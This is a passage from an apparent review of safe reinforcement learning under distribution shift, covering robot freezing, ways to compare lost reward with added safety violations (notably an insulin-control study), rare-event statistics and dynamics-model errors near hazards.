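- A learned filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) got worse on both of its measures with unfamiliar objects. For example, the robot managed to touch a harmless object in 60 percent of trials instead of 74.
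- The filter from *AnySafe* accepts a picture of a new thing to avoid, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that the picture resembles something from training.

Two papers on transfer between tasks give conflicting evidence. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained agents to respect limits on what they were authorized to do. The trained agents still broke fewer limits when the researchers reworded or narrowed the permissions, and they did more useful work when the permissions expanded. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) found that a simulated drone could imitate safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on familiar tasks, but had considerably more trouble applying the safe teacher's behavior to new ones. The paper attributes this to the safe way to do a task depending on the task's details in a more complicated way. That contradicts the idea that safety is the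 simpler job, at least when safety requires more than stopping.

### Freezing

Caution can make the task fail first. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, describes the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot among people stops or barely moves because it rates most nearby actions as risky. *HiCrowd* (2026), for instance, measures freezing as the percentage of time steps at which the robot's speed is zero.

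A shift can trigger freezing even when the danger hasn't changed. The shield of Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues gives each action the score

predicted safety margin − 2LΓ,

where Γ is a running estimate of the shield's prediction error and L measures how sharply the margin changes from state to state. Actions with a positive score pass. Suppose L is 1 and the predicted margin is 0.3. If Γ is 0.05, the score is 0.2 and the action passes. If an unfamiliar floor raises Γ to 0.2, the score drops to −0.1 and the shield blocks the same action. As predictions get worse, more actions fail the test, so the robot loses progress before it causes harm.

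Kwon, Moeini and colleagues saw a milder form of this with a related shield for SCARED. They tested it on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, at target speeds that were new but within the training range. The shield cut mean cost from 1.84 to 0.35, but mean return also fell, from about 253 to 154. HalfCheetah had the largest prediction errors of their five environments. They suggest these errors made the shield too cautious.

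Robots navigating crowds can fail at their task far more often when the environment changes. *TASC* (2026) cites results for MODSRL, a navigation method that ran out of time in 1.6 percent of episodes with 10 pedestrians and 4.8 percent with 15. In a randomized version of the environment, these figures rose to 12.8 and 38.2 percent. Timeouts are only a rough measure of how often robots freeze, because robots can also time out after long detours.

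*TASC*'s own robot hardly ever timed out. When the number of pedestrians rose from five to ten, its success rate fell from 93.4 to 78.8 percent, mainly because its collision rate rose from 4.5 to 17.4 percent. Most of these collisions were simulated pedestrians walking into a robot they had seen, which stopping might not have prevented. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) shows that freezing is not inevitable either, reporting few freezes and a high rate of collision-free success in crowds denser than those used for training.

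None of these results quite shows return collapsing under a shift while cost stays within budget. The closest are the hidden-physics tests by Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, in which CPO and another cautious method, Saute, kept cost low at the expense of return. But their returns had often been low in training too, so the shift may not have been the cause.

### Safe because idle

Those who think safety fails first can reply that an agent that does nothing is only trivially safe. A switched-off robot would satisfy almost any cost limit without having learned to be careful.

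Whether this reply succeeds depends on the question. A stalled robot is better for the people near it than one that keeps working and hits them, and freezing is a real counterexample to the threshold claim, which is about which limit the agent crosses first. But freezing is poor evidence that a learned constraint still works in the new environment, because an idle agent rarely gets a chance to break it. On SafeLife's changing prune levels, Miret and colleagues' baseline agent caused few side effects, but it did very little and didn't solve the task.

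Incompetence doesn't guarantee even this trivial kind of safety. When He and colleagues trained CPO on Doggo, a four-legged robot, the robot earned no meaningful reward and still violated constraints, even with their extra cost function. An agent that has lost its skill is safe only if failing leaves it still and harmless, and a clumsy four-legged robot may thrash instead.

Comparing agents at the same budget can reveal empty caution. With a budget near 1 in SafeDarkRoom, SCARED collected a total return of less than 10 over its test episodes. With the shield of Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, it collected more than 40 and stayed within budget, so most of its earlier loss of return was unnecessary for safety. Another check is the share of successful episodes that were unsafe, which an agent can't improve by idling. In the group of household-robot models from *SafeVLA-Bench*, that share was 45.5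 to 47.5 percent for weak and strong models alike.

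## How to compare lost reward with added violations

A third view is that we can't say whether safety or skill degrades more until we choose a scale for comparing them. Return and cost have no common unit, because designers who set a cost budget never have to decide how much progress towards a goal is worth one step in a hazard. Two researchers can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether safety or skill degraded more.

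The diabetes study by Kwon, Lamp and Feng is a good test of this view because it gives two measures, with their spread, for the same policies before and after a shift.

### One training patient, nine new ones

The simulator in this study covers three forms of diabetes (type 1, type 2 with an insulin pump and type 2 without one) in children, adolescents and adults, which makes nine groups. Kwon, Lamp and Feng trained eight constrained algorithms on a single patient from each group for 5 million steps, using three random seeds. They then tested the policies, without further training, on nine other patients from the same group.

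Time in range is the share of time that a patient's glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per deciliter. The risk index gives each glucose value G the score

10 × f(G)², where f(G) = 1.509 × (ln(G)^1.084 − 5.381),

and averages the scores. The score is zero at a glucose of about 112. It is about 7.7 at both 70 and 180, and about 18 at a dangerously low 54.

The table shows the averages for the training patients and the new ones. The last three columns give the changes as percentages of the training value.

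| Algorithm | Time in range | Risk index | Change in time in range | Change in risk index | Change in time out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% → 76.7% | 4.09 → 5.72 | −12% | +40% | +83% |
| CUP | 89.4% → 77.7% | 3.27 → 5.88 | −13% | +80% | +110% |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% → 75.4% | 3.50 → 6.27 | −14% | +79% | +106% |
| CRPO | 84.9% → 74.5% | 4.12 → 6.14 | −12% | +49% | +69% |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% → 75.2% | 4.07 → 6.23 | −12% | +53% | +69% |
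| RCPO | 83.0% → 74.1% | 4.70 → 6.40 | −11% | +36% | +52% |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% → 74.4% | 4.80 → 6.60 | −10% | +38% | +49% |
| PCPO | 36.7% → 38.8% | 20.34 → 19.97 | +5% | −2% | −3% |

CPO's time in range fell from 87.28 to 76.73 percent, a relative loss of 12 percent, while its risk index rose from 4.09 to 5.72, an increase of 40 percent. If time in range measures task performance and the risk index measures safety, safety seems to have degraded more than three times as much.

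But a patient who is in range 87.28 percent of the time is out of range for the other 12.72 percent. Time out of range rose to 23.27 percent on the new patients, an increase of 83 percent. By this measure, task performance seems to have degraded twice as much as safety, although the glucose readings are the same. The ranking reverses for all seven algorithms that learned to control glucose.

The reversal happens because a percentage change depends on where zero is. A drop of 10.55 points is small relative to 87 but large relative to 13. Percentages also depend on how steeply a measure rises. The risk index squares distances, and taking the square root of the two CPO averages would reduce the 40 percent rise to 18 percent.

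Rewards often have no natural zero. Suppose an agent's return in a lunar-landing simulation falls from 100 to 50, a loss of half when measured from zero. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of robust reinforcement learning methods, reports a random policy's return in that simulation as about −214. Measured from that level, the agent has lost only 16 percent.

Percentages also tend to make cost look worse than return under large shifts. If return can't go below zero, it can fall by at most 100 percent, while Car's cost can rise from 25 to 1,000, an increase of 3,900 percent.

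### Spread and pass marks

Another option is to divide each change by the measure's standard deviation. On the training patients, CPO's standard deviation, apparently across the three training runs, was 2.22 points for time in range and 0.65 for the risk index. Time in range therefore fell by 4.8 standard deviations, and the risk index rose by 2.5. Using time out of range instead would also give a change of 4.8, because it has the same standard deviation as time in range.

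This scale avoids the reversal, but its unit, the spread among three training runs, has little to do with how much a change matters to a patient. The FOCOPS runs had a standard deviation of only 0.44 points, so its loss of 12.7 points comes to 29 standard deviations. CPO lost only slightly fewer points, but its loss comes to fewer than five standard deviations. For CRPO and TRPO-Lag, the risk index moved slightly more than time in range on this scale, so the ranking of the two measures also varies across algorithms.

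Distance to a pass mark is closer to what operators want to know. On the training patients, CPO exceeded the study's 80 percent mark for time in range by 7.28 points and stayed below the risk limit of 5 by 0.91. Under the shift, time in range fell by about 1.4 times its margin and risk rose by about 1.8 times its margin, so the policy failed both tests, and risk failed by somewhat more relative to its margin.

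We can also ask which limit the policy would reach first as patients became less like the one it trained on. If both measures changed linearly, the risk index would pass 5 after 56 percent of the shift, and time in range would drop below 80 percent after 69 percent. The risk index would reach its limit first for all seven competent algorithms. This gives the threshold claim some support, but the result is fragile. The study didn't test intermediate patients, and CPO would miss the time-in-range mark first if that mark were 82 percent instead of 80. Any comparison based on pass marks also depends on arbitrary choices about the limits, including the zero slack that a binding budget creates.

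### What the diabetes gap consists of

Training episodes in this study last one day, but test episodes last seven. Kwon, Lamp and Feng present new patients and the longer horizon as two tests. If the figures for the training patients came from one-day episodes, the table would mix the effects of new patients and longer episodes.

That doesn't seem to be the case, because an appendix to the paper says performance on the training patients was also measured over seven days, though it doesn't refer to this table by name. Both measures are also averages over time, so a longer episode doesn't automatically raise them as it would a total. The horizon therefore probably doesn't explain the gap between the columns. It may have lowered the scores in both, in which case the policies did better in the conditions they trained in than the training column shows.

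The choice of patients is a bigger problem, because each group's training patient may be easier to treat than the other nine. Testing this would require training policies on those nine and measuring how well they did. When Kwon, Lamp and Feng added a shield based on glucose predictions, CPO's time in range for type 2 patients with a pump rose by 13.5 points, to 95 percent. These patients were evidently not too difficult to control, which suggests that much of the loss in this group was avoidable.

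The study also provides less evidence about the trained constraint than its title suggests. The algorithms had a cost limit of 100 per one-day episode, but the paper reports clinical measures for the new patients and doesn't compare the policies' costs with that limit. The results show that policies missed clinical targets, which isn't quite the same as violating the constraint.

Task and safety also overlap in this study because both concern the patient's health. The overlap begins in training. The agent's reward is mostly based on how much its action is predicted to lower a glucose risk score over the next two hours, compared with doing nothing, and its cost is based on the same score.

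It might be better to count high glucose as a task failure, since insulin is meant to lower it, and low glucose as a safety failure, since too much insulin can cause it. CPO's failures then look like safety failures. In the three forms of diabetes, its rates of low-glucose events were 12.4, 8.8 and 16.5 percent, compared with 0.3, 2.1 and 0.6 percent for high glucose. However, the paper doesn't give these rates for the training patients, so the policies may also have caused too many low-glucose events before the shift.

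### Measuring against a budget and a best result

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually divide cost by the budget, so anything above 1 is a violation. They put return on a separate scale. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows a common convention for agents trained on recorded data, in which the lowest return in the dataset scores 0 and the highest scores 1.

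Both halves of this convention depend on choices unrelated to the agent. In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), some tasks have budgets of 10, 20 and 40, so an agent with a cost of 30 would score 3, 1.5 or 0.75 depending on the budget. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages final scores over three budgets, so an agent that scored 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5 would average just under 1 despite exceeding one budget.

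*GAS* (2026) divides return by the best return in the dataset, without using the worst. If returns in the dataset range from 200 to 400, an agent whose return drops from 300 to 250 loses 0.125 on this scale but 0.25 on the more common one, where the worst return is 0 and the best is 1.

In their simulated tests, As and colleagues use a more informative reference. They divide cost by the budget and return by the best performance possible in the test environment, so an agent doesn't lose points if a slippery floor makes every robot slower.

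The scale adjusts for unavoidable losses of return, but the budget isn't adjusted for unavoidable harm. If the slippery floor also makes every robot skid more, all the extra cost counts against the agent, including the part that no policy could avoid. That may be right for deciding whether to use a robot, because people near it don't care whether the harm was avoidable. It is less suitable for finding out whether learned caution generalizes worse than learned skill. The best result used for comparison should also come from policies that respect the budget. Otherwise, an agent that gives up return to stay within the budget will seem to have lost skill.

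### Prices and retrained agents

The Lagrange multiplier gives an exchange rate between return and cost. In the earlier example, a slippery floor that changed both by 8 percent lowered Car's return by about 1.8 and raised its cost by 2. At Car's rate of 0.3 units of return per unit of cost, the added cost is equivalent to 0.6 units of return, about a third of the return lost.

But this rate measures what the agent could gain by causing harm, not how bad the harm is, so it would be the same whether the hazards were puddles or people. It also comes from the training environment and can be quite different elsewhere. If the constraint doesn't bind in training, the rate is zero, and violations after the shift don't affect the score. Mankowitz and colleagues' walker would get a perfect safety score even though it broke its limit with longer thighs, because its multiplier had already fallen to zero.

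Regret compares the agent with one retrained in the new environment. Suppose the slippery floor lowers the return of careful and fast driving by 8 percent each and raises the cost of each by 8 percent. A retrained Car would have to drive carefully a little more often to stay within its budget of 25. Its return would be about 19.7, lower than the old agent's 20.2. So the old agent has no regret on return, because the floor made that loss unavoidable. Its only failure is exceeding its budget by 2.

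The same result is therefore a tie when measured in percentages, about three times worse for return than for safety when measured by the multiplier, and entirely a safety failure when measured by regret. Regret seems the best of the three for studying what generalizes, because it separates the shift's effect on the environment from what the agent failed to carry over. But it requires retraining an agent for every shift, which is impossible if the new environment is a real road or a real patient, and a poorly retrained agent makes the old one look better than it is. An old agent can also collect extra return by breaking the rules, as Car does here, so regret on return means little unless it is reported with the excess violations.

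### How much shift it takes

Researchers can test the threshold claim without an exchange rate by gradually increasing the shift and recording the shift sizes at which return first drops below its minimum and cost first exceeds its budget. Testing the rate claim still requires an exchange rate, and none of those above is neutral.

Chen and colleagues grade their shifts in this way, though mainly to compare algorithms on return. For three simulated walking and running robots, they change gravity by 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent in either direction. A grid this coarse can't separate two failures that both occur between 10 and 20 percent. Some shifts also have no natural order. One of their tests tampers with the agent's actions in several ways, and they note that these have no single measure of distance from normal conditions.

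Sizes of different shifts aren't comparable. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a simulated runner that lost 84 percent of its return when its observations contained random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, but only 34 percent when its actions contained noise of the same size. They warn that equal noise levels need not be equally strong changes. For the same reason, if safety cost exceeds its budget after a small change in friction while return stays high after a large change in mass, that doesn't show that safety is more fragile. Cost and return have to be measured under the same shift.

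### Nothing left to lose

PCPO is the only algorithm in the diabetes study that did slightly better on new patients. Its time in range rose from 36.7 percent on the patients it trained on to 38.8 percent on new ones, and its risk index fell from 20.34 to 19.97. Judged only by these changes, PCPO is the most robust of the eight algorithms, even though its low time in range makes it by far the worst. Kwon, Lamp and Feng call this poor performance a training failure rather than a generalization problem.

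A policy that has learned very little has little performance to lose, so a small change after a shift is no evidence that anything generalized. This floor effect can also occur between two levels of a shift. Wibowo and colleagues recalculated results for a simulated robot hand whose controller, VRL3, succeeded 90 percent of the time in training. Its success rate fell to zero under easy changes of color and stayed at zero under hard ones. A comparison of only the easy and hard versions would show no decline, but they describe such cases as "persistent poor performance rather than robustness".

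Milder forms are harder to spot. In a driving simulator under difficult weather, the method SRM finished with almost twice the return of the method DrQ, 45 against 23, even though SRM had lost 51 percent of its return and DrQ only 40 percent. DrQ had started with a much lower return.

Floor effects can distort the comparison between skill and safety in either direction. An agent that rarely reached its goal in training can't lose much return, so its safety will seem more fragile than its skill. Skill will seem more fragile if the agent already spent most of its time in hazards, because its safety can't get much worse. Averaging over many agents doesn't remove the problem if some had failed before the shift. In the diabetes study, for example, including PCPO would make the average loss in both measures look smaller.

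### A minimum standard for reporting

No scale is right for every purpose, but a study can give readers enough to apply their own. At a minimum, it should report:

- Average return, average cost and the cost budget in their original units, before and after the shift. Anyone can turn these into percentages or normalized scores, but a normalized score can't be turned back without its reference values.
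- Return and cost from the same episodes, under the same shift and over the same length of time. For a humanoid robot, Chen and colleagues measured performance under five changes outside the training range but safety under delayed actions, so the two results can't show which was more fragile.
- Pass marks for both measures, chosen before the test, and the share of episodes with each of the four combinations of competence and safety, because averages can hide a few disastrous episodes.
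- Results at several sizes of each shift, including some small ones. A single large shift often breaks both limits and leaves no evidence of which broke first.
- Results for an agent that does nothing and, where possible, for one trained in the new environment. The first exposes floor effects and empty caution, and the second shows how much of the loss was avoidable.
- The spread across training runs and, separately, across test environments. Three runs of one algorithm can agree closely while its patients fare very differently. Chen and colleagues use five runs per method, which is still few for rare harm.

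A study should also state whether the agent ever learned the constraint. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a robot arm has to open a drawer without pushing its joints too close to their limits. A policy trained with SPiDR and one trained with ordinary domain randomization both opened the drawer in 99.6 percent of episodes. The SPiDR policy stayed within the joint-limit budget in 84 percent of them, and the other policy in none. These results are a good reason to report performance and safety separately, but they aren't evidence that a constraint failed to generalize, because ordinary domain randomization doesn't use the constraint in training.

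The diabetes study meets the first requirement for its clinical measures, so readers can recalculate its results on many scales. Its most useful extension would be to train policies on some of the other nine patients to find out how much of the lost time in range a policy could have kept.

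## Whether small shifts move rare violations more than average return

Patients in the diabetes study spent at least a tenth of their time out of range even before the shift, so harm was common enough to measure easily. Many safety limits concern much rarer events, such as one collision in a thousand trips. For some kinds of harm, a small shift can multiply the rate of such events while hardly moving average return, as is often argued. But this effect depends on the harm being rare, and rare rewards can be just as sensitive to a shift.

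### The edge of a bell curve

Suppose Car's clearance from a hazard is normally distributed across passes, with an average of three standard deviations. Car enters the hazard when the clearance falls below zero, which happens with probability 0.00135, or about once in 740 passes. If a slightly slippery floor moves the whole distribution 0.3 standard deviations towards the hazard, the average clearance drops by a tenth, but the probability of entry rises to 0.0035, about 2.6 times what it was.

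| Average clearance before the shift | Unsafe passes before | Unsafe passes after | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.35% | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 3.4 in a million | 13.3 in a million | 3.9 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 6 in a billion | 6.1 |

The multiplier grows because a bell curve falls by a larger factor with each step away from its center. At a distance of m standard deviations, its height is proportional to exp(−m²/2). Moving δ closer to the center multiplies the height by exp(mδ − δ²/2), which increases with m. The agents with the widest margins therefore have the largest relative increase in harm but the smallest absolute increase. The same shift adds about 83 unsafe passes per thousand in the first row and 10 per million in the fourth.

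Average return depends on the middle of a distribution rather than its tails. If Car's return has a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of 2, a drop of 0.3 standard deviations lowers the mean by less than 3 percent, to 21.4.

Some shifts make violations more common without changing the average. If the slippery floor increases the clearance's standard deviation by 10 percent but leaves its mean the same, unsafe passes become 2.4 times as common at a margin of three standard deviations and 6.3 times as common at a margin of 4.5.

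### One bound for reward and cost

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, appears to conflict with all this, because it limits the change in return and the change in cost by the same expression. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* proves a version for cost. Take one policy with the same starting states in the simulator and in reality, a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and a discount factor γ of 0.99. Let ε be the total variation distance between the simulated and real probabilities of the next state, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any event, and set it to 0.001. The bound then follows in four steps:

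1. Let V(s) be the expected discounted cost from state s onward in the real environment. Each step costs at most 1, so V(s) lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) = 100.
2. Imagine an episode that runs in the simulator for t steps and in reality after that. Postponing the switch by one step changes a single transition, so the expected value of V at the next state changes by at most ε × 100 = 0.1.
3. That state comes t + 1 steps into the episode, so discounting reduces the change to at most 0.1 × γᵗ⁺¹.
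4. Postponing the switch forever turns a fully real episode into a fully simulated one. The changes add up to at most 0.1 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.1 × 99 = 9.9.

In symbols, if c is the largest possible cost per step,

|real cost − simulated cost| ≤ γεc / (1 − γ)².

Like the bound from As and colleagues, this one can also be derived for return, which can likewise change by up to 9.9 out of a possible 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. But if the agent was just meeting a cost budget of 1, its cost could rise to 10.9, almost eleven times the budget, while a return of 80 could fall only to 70.1.

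A simple example shows that the changes the bound allows can occur. Suppose an agent earns 0.8 at every step in simulation and never incurs any cost. In reality, each step also carries a 0.001 chance of dropping it into a pit, where it earns nothing and incurs a cost of 1 at every step from then on. Its expected cost rises from 0 to 9.0, nine times a budget of 1, while its expected return falls from 80 to 72.8.

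The pit reduces the agent's reward by about as much as it increases harm. The outcomes look so different because designers usually set the cost budget near the bottom of its scale, while a competent agent's return is near the top. The same shift could eliminate the entire return of an agent whose return was only 1.

The lemma is also consistent with the bell-curve argument, because the lemma limits the absolute change in probability, while the argument's multiplier is a ratio. Moving a normal distribution by 0.3 standard deviations produces a total variation distance of about 0.12, so the probability of an unsafe pass could rise by up to 0.12. At a margin of three standard deviations, the probability rises by only 0.002, but that makes it 2.6 times as large.

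### Rare rewards and heavy tails

If a robot earns a reward only when it throws a ball at least three standard deviations farther than its average, a shift that shortens every throw by 0.3 standard deviations cuts its success rate from 0.00135 to 0.00048 and its average return by 64 percent. Average return on a task the agent seldom completes can therefore be as sensitive to small shifts as the violation rate for a safety limit it rarely breaks.

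The multiplier also depends on the shape of the tail. If the chance of an unsafe event falls exponentially with distance, as in a Laplace distribution, the shift multiplies it by about 1.5 at any margin. If the chance falls with the inverse cube of the margin, the multiplier is 1.4 at a margin of three and 1.2 at 4.5, the reverse of the pattern in the table. Real accidents may well have heavy tails. When most of them come from an occasional sensor fault that can send the robot anywhere, a slightly smaller clearance has little effect on how often they happen.

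Some shifts widen the margin. A floor with more grip might increase Car's clearance from the hazard by 0.3 standard deviations, which would cut unsafe passes by 64 percent.

### What a clean record proves

Testers may not notice even when rare harm becomes several times more common. If an unsafe event has probability p in each episode, the chance of seeing none in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, so a tester who sees no events can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. For example, a thousand episodes without an unsafe event are compatible with a rate of 3 in 1,000.

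If an agent's accident rate rises from 1 in 10,000 episodes to 1 in 1,000 after a shift, a tester who runs 300 episodes in the new environment has a 74 percent chance of seeing no accident. If returns have a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of 5, the same 300 episodes are enough to estimate the average return to within about 0.6.

In the bell-curve example, a tester who measures average clearance needs about 175 passes before the shift and 175 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift of 0.3 standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance level. A tester who counts unsafe passes needs about 8,400 both before and after if the margin is three standard deviations, and 1.3 million if it is 4.5. But the tester who measures clearance doesn't know the shape of the tail, which is needed to convert clearance into an accident rate.

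It also becomes harder to show that a policy still meets a limit on average cost as its slack, the gap between its average cost and the limit, shrinks. According to *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, when random variation in the cost estimate is the main obstacle, the amount of data the paper's test needs grows roughly with the variance divided by the square of the slack. Halving the slack therefore roughly quadruples the data needed, and the test cannot certify a policy with no slack, however much data it has.

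Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, showed that random testing can easily miss rare failures. They trained simulated humanoid robots to stand without falling, for about 300,000 episodes each. The median trained robot fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing it fall. When they tried to pick the most reliable of 50 robots saved at different points in training, random testing found no falls in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36 against each other.

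To fix this, they trained a network on the falls of earlier versions of the robot, which fell more often, then started more test episodes from positions the network rated as risky. Importance sampling corrects for the extra tests from these positions. If a risky position appears in the tests 100 times as often as it would naturally, each fall from it counts as a hundredth of a fall. To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 percent confidence, this method needed 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

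The method assumes that earlier versions of the agent fail in similar ways to the final one. A new environment can break that assumption by causing falls that no earlier version had. Uesato and colleagues tested only under training conditions, so their results show how to measure rare harm but not how a shift affects it.

Later work applies the same idea more widely:

- *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses it for a four-legged robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 simulated runs. Collecting 100 failures at random would take some 280,000 runs.
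- *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which tests language models, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) both keep some ordinary samples among the risky ones. If a tenth of the samples are ordinary, no failure can count more than ten times, so a surprising one can't swamp the estimate.
- Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, study events as rare as one in a billion in the output of language models. They alter a model's weights to make the event more common, then correct for the change.

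### Limits on the mean, the probability and the tail

Whether a rare event violates a constraint depends on what the constraint limits. A policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still cause rare disasters. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) therefore adds up only the amount by which each step's cost exceeds a limit, so steps below the limit can't offset steps above it.

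A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad outcome, for example by requiring that at most 1 percent of episodes have a cost above 100. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst 5 percent of episodes, or of another chosen share. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) handles limits on the mean, the probability of bad states, CVaR and variance in one framework by learning the whole distribution of costs instead of only its average.

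The table compares three of these limits for a hypothetical agent. Before either shift, 99.5 percent of its episodes have a cost of 15 and the other 0.5 percent have a cost of 400. One shift makes the high-cost episodes three times as common, and another raises their cost to 900.

| Measure and limit | Before | Bad episodes more common | Bad episodes more costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at most 25 | 16.9 | 20.8 | 19.4 |
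| Share of episodes above 100, at most 1% | 0.5% | **1.5%** | 0.5% |
| CVaR of the worst 5%, at most 100 | 53.5 | **130.5** | **103.5** |

The agent meets the limit on average cost throughout. The chance constraint reflects the change in how often disasters happen but not in how bad they are, while CVaR reflects both. But CVaR is harder to estimate because only one episode in 20 contributes to it.

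### Graded tests

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) provide some of the most detailed measurements of rare violations and average return under the same shifts in *CORE-RL*. They ran each trained policy for 10,000 episodes in each test condition and counted task failures separately from episodes with a cost above 100. That threshold is four times the average cost allowed in training, so these episodes are in the tail. The table gives results for agents trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, which uses a multiplier. Ant is a four-legged robot that has to run without breaking a speed limit.

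| Robot and shift | Average return | Average cost | Episodes above 100, per 10,000 | Failed tasks, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, no shift | 2,881 | 29.8 | 0 | 76 |
| Ant, bounded sensor errors, size 0.03 | 2,790 | 37.2 | 1 | 92 |
| Ant, bounded sensor errors, size 0.06 | 2,539 | 48.8 | 48 | 265 |
| Ant, the same errors in sensors and actions | 2,292 | 39.3 | 14 | 621 |
| Ant, Gaussian sensor noise, size 0.05 | −52 | 2.6 | 0 | 9,198 |
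| Point, no shift | 21.7 | 29.3 | 209 | 80 |
| Point, uniform sensor noise, size 0.05 | 3.6 | 26.1 | 824 | 1,818 |
| Car, no shift | 23.4 | 28.9 | 300 | 164 |
| Car, actions delayed by five steps | 18.6 | 28.5 | 262 | 163 |

The first three rows for Ant fit the tail argument well. Return fell by 12 percent, while the number of episodes above 100 rose from zero to 48. By the 3/n rule, the original rate of such episodes was probably no more than 3 in 10,000, so the rate probably rose at least tenfold. Failed tasks were also rare at first, and they became 3.5 times as common. Rarity therefore explains this part of the result better than a weakness specific to safety does.

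The next two rows show the opposite pattern. When errors also affected Ant's actions, it lost more return and failed more tasks, but fewer episodes went above 100. Under Gaussian noise, task performance collapsed and no episodes went above 100. This is probably because a robot that runs badly or falls early is less likely to break a speed limit.

Point's average cost fell by 11 percent, while its episodes with a cost above 100 became four times as common. Someone who monitored only the average cost would have concluded that Point had become safer. However, Point also lost 84 percent of its return. When its actions were delayed, Car lost a fifth of its return with no increase in episodes with a cost above 100.

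An agent's training also affects whether a shift harms its safety or its task performance. GS and colleagues rearranged Car's surroundings in a way they call "mild". For PPO, which has no constraint, the share of episodes above 100 rose from 20 to 91 percent, but the agent never failed the task. For PPO with a multiplier, task failures rose from 10 to 62 percent of episodes, while episodes above 100 fell from 3.7 to 1.5 percent.

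Each algorithm produced only one policy per robot, so the counts are precise for that policy but may not hold for another training run. The three agents in the table also exceeded the training budget of 25 on average before any shift, so they can't be used to test whether a shift pushes an agent over budget before it makes the agent fail at the task. The measurements still rule out a general rule that small shifts move rare violations more than return. The multiplier can be large when harm is rare and the shift pushes the agent towards it, but several of the shifts pushed the agent away from it.

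### An experiment that would settle it

To find out whether small shifts affect safety in particular or rare events in general, researchers would have to vary event type and rarity separately. They could train one set of agents that have unsafe events in about 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 episodes, and a second set that earns the reward at the same rates. Each combination of event type and rate would need at least ten training runs. The researchers would then raise and lower friction in steps of 1 percent and record return, cost and clearance from the same episodes.

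At the lowest rate, a million episodes per setting would yield about 100 violations, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20 percent. A fast simulator could run that many episodes, and importance sampling could reduce the number needed. The recorded clearances would also show whether the tails are thin enough for the bell-curve argument to apply.

The comparison should use factors instead of percentages. In the bell-curve example, unsafe events become 2.6 times as common and rare successes 2.8 times as rare, which are nearly equal changes. If the changes are also nearly equal in real agents at every level of rarity, safety limits are fragile only because people set them on rare events. If harm changes by a much larger factor than equally rare rewards do, something about learned constraints must make them generalize worse.

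## Whether dynamics models are least accurate near unsafe states

Many agents choose actions using a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Such an agent can keep within a limit on unsafe events only as well as its model predicts them. If these models are least accurate near hazards, learned constraints have a specific weakness in addition to the rarity of unsafe events.

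### Choosing among imagined futures

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma et al., 2021) describes the basic loop. The agent looks for a policy that does well inside its current model, tries it in the real environment, and refits the model to all the data collected so far. Some agents plan again at every step instead of learning a policy. In one of the paper's tests, with the simulated runner HalfCheetah, the planner uses the model to predict the outcomes of 500 sequences of 30 actions. If at least 50 stay within the cost limit, it keeps the 50 with the highest predicted return. Otherwise it keeps the 50 with the lowest predicted cost. It then generates new sequences similar to those it kept, and after five rounds it carries out the first action of the resulting sequence.

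Dynamics models may be least accurate near unsafe states because they have little training data there. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) point out that an agent has to visit unsafe states to model them well, but needs a good model to avoid them. Human operators can make the shortage worse. According to *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, people steering a robot remotely may stop recording when they see a collision coming, which leaves only safe trajectories in the dataset.

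The model then has to extrapolate near hazards, and the planner favors plans whose extrapolated outcomes look best. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, warns that optimizers tend to find inputs where a model wrongly predicts high returns or complete safety. An agent that learns only from recorded data never collects the experience that would correct these errors.

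This can happen even if the errors are unbiased. Suppose all 500 imagined sequences have a true cost of 30, the limit is 25, and the forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. About 79 sequences will appear to meet the limit, although none does. The planner needs only 50, so it picks the ones with the highest predicted return from those 79.

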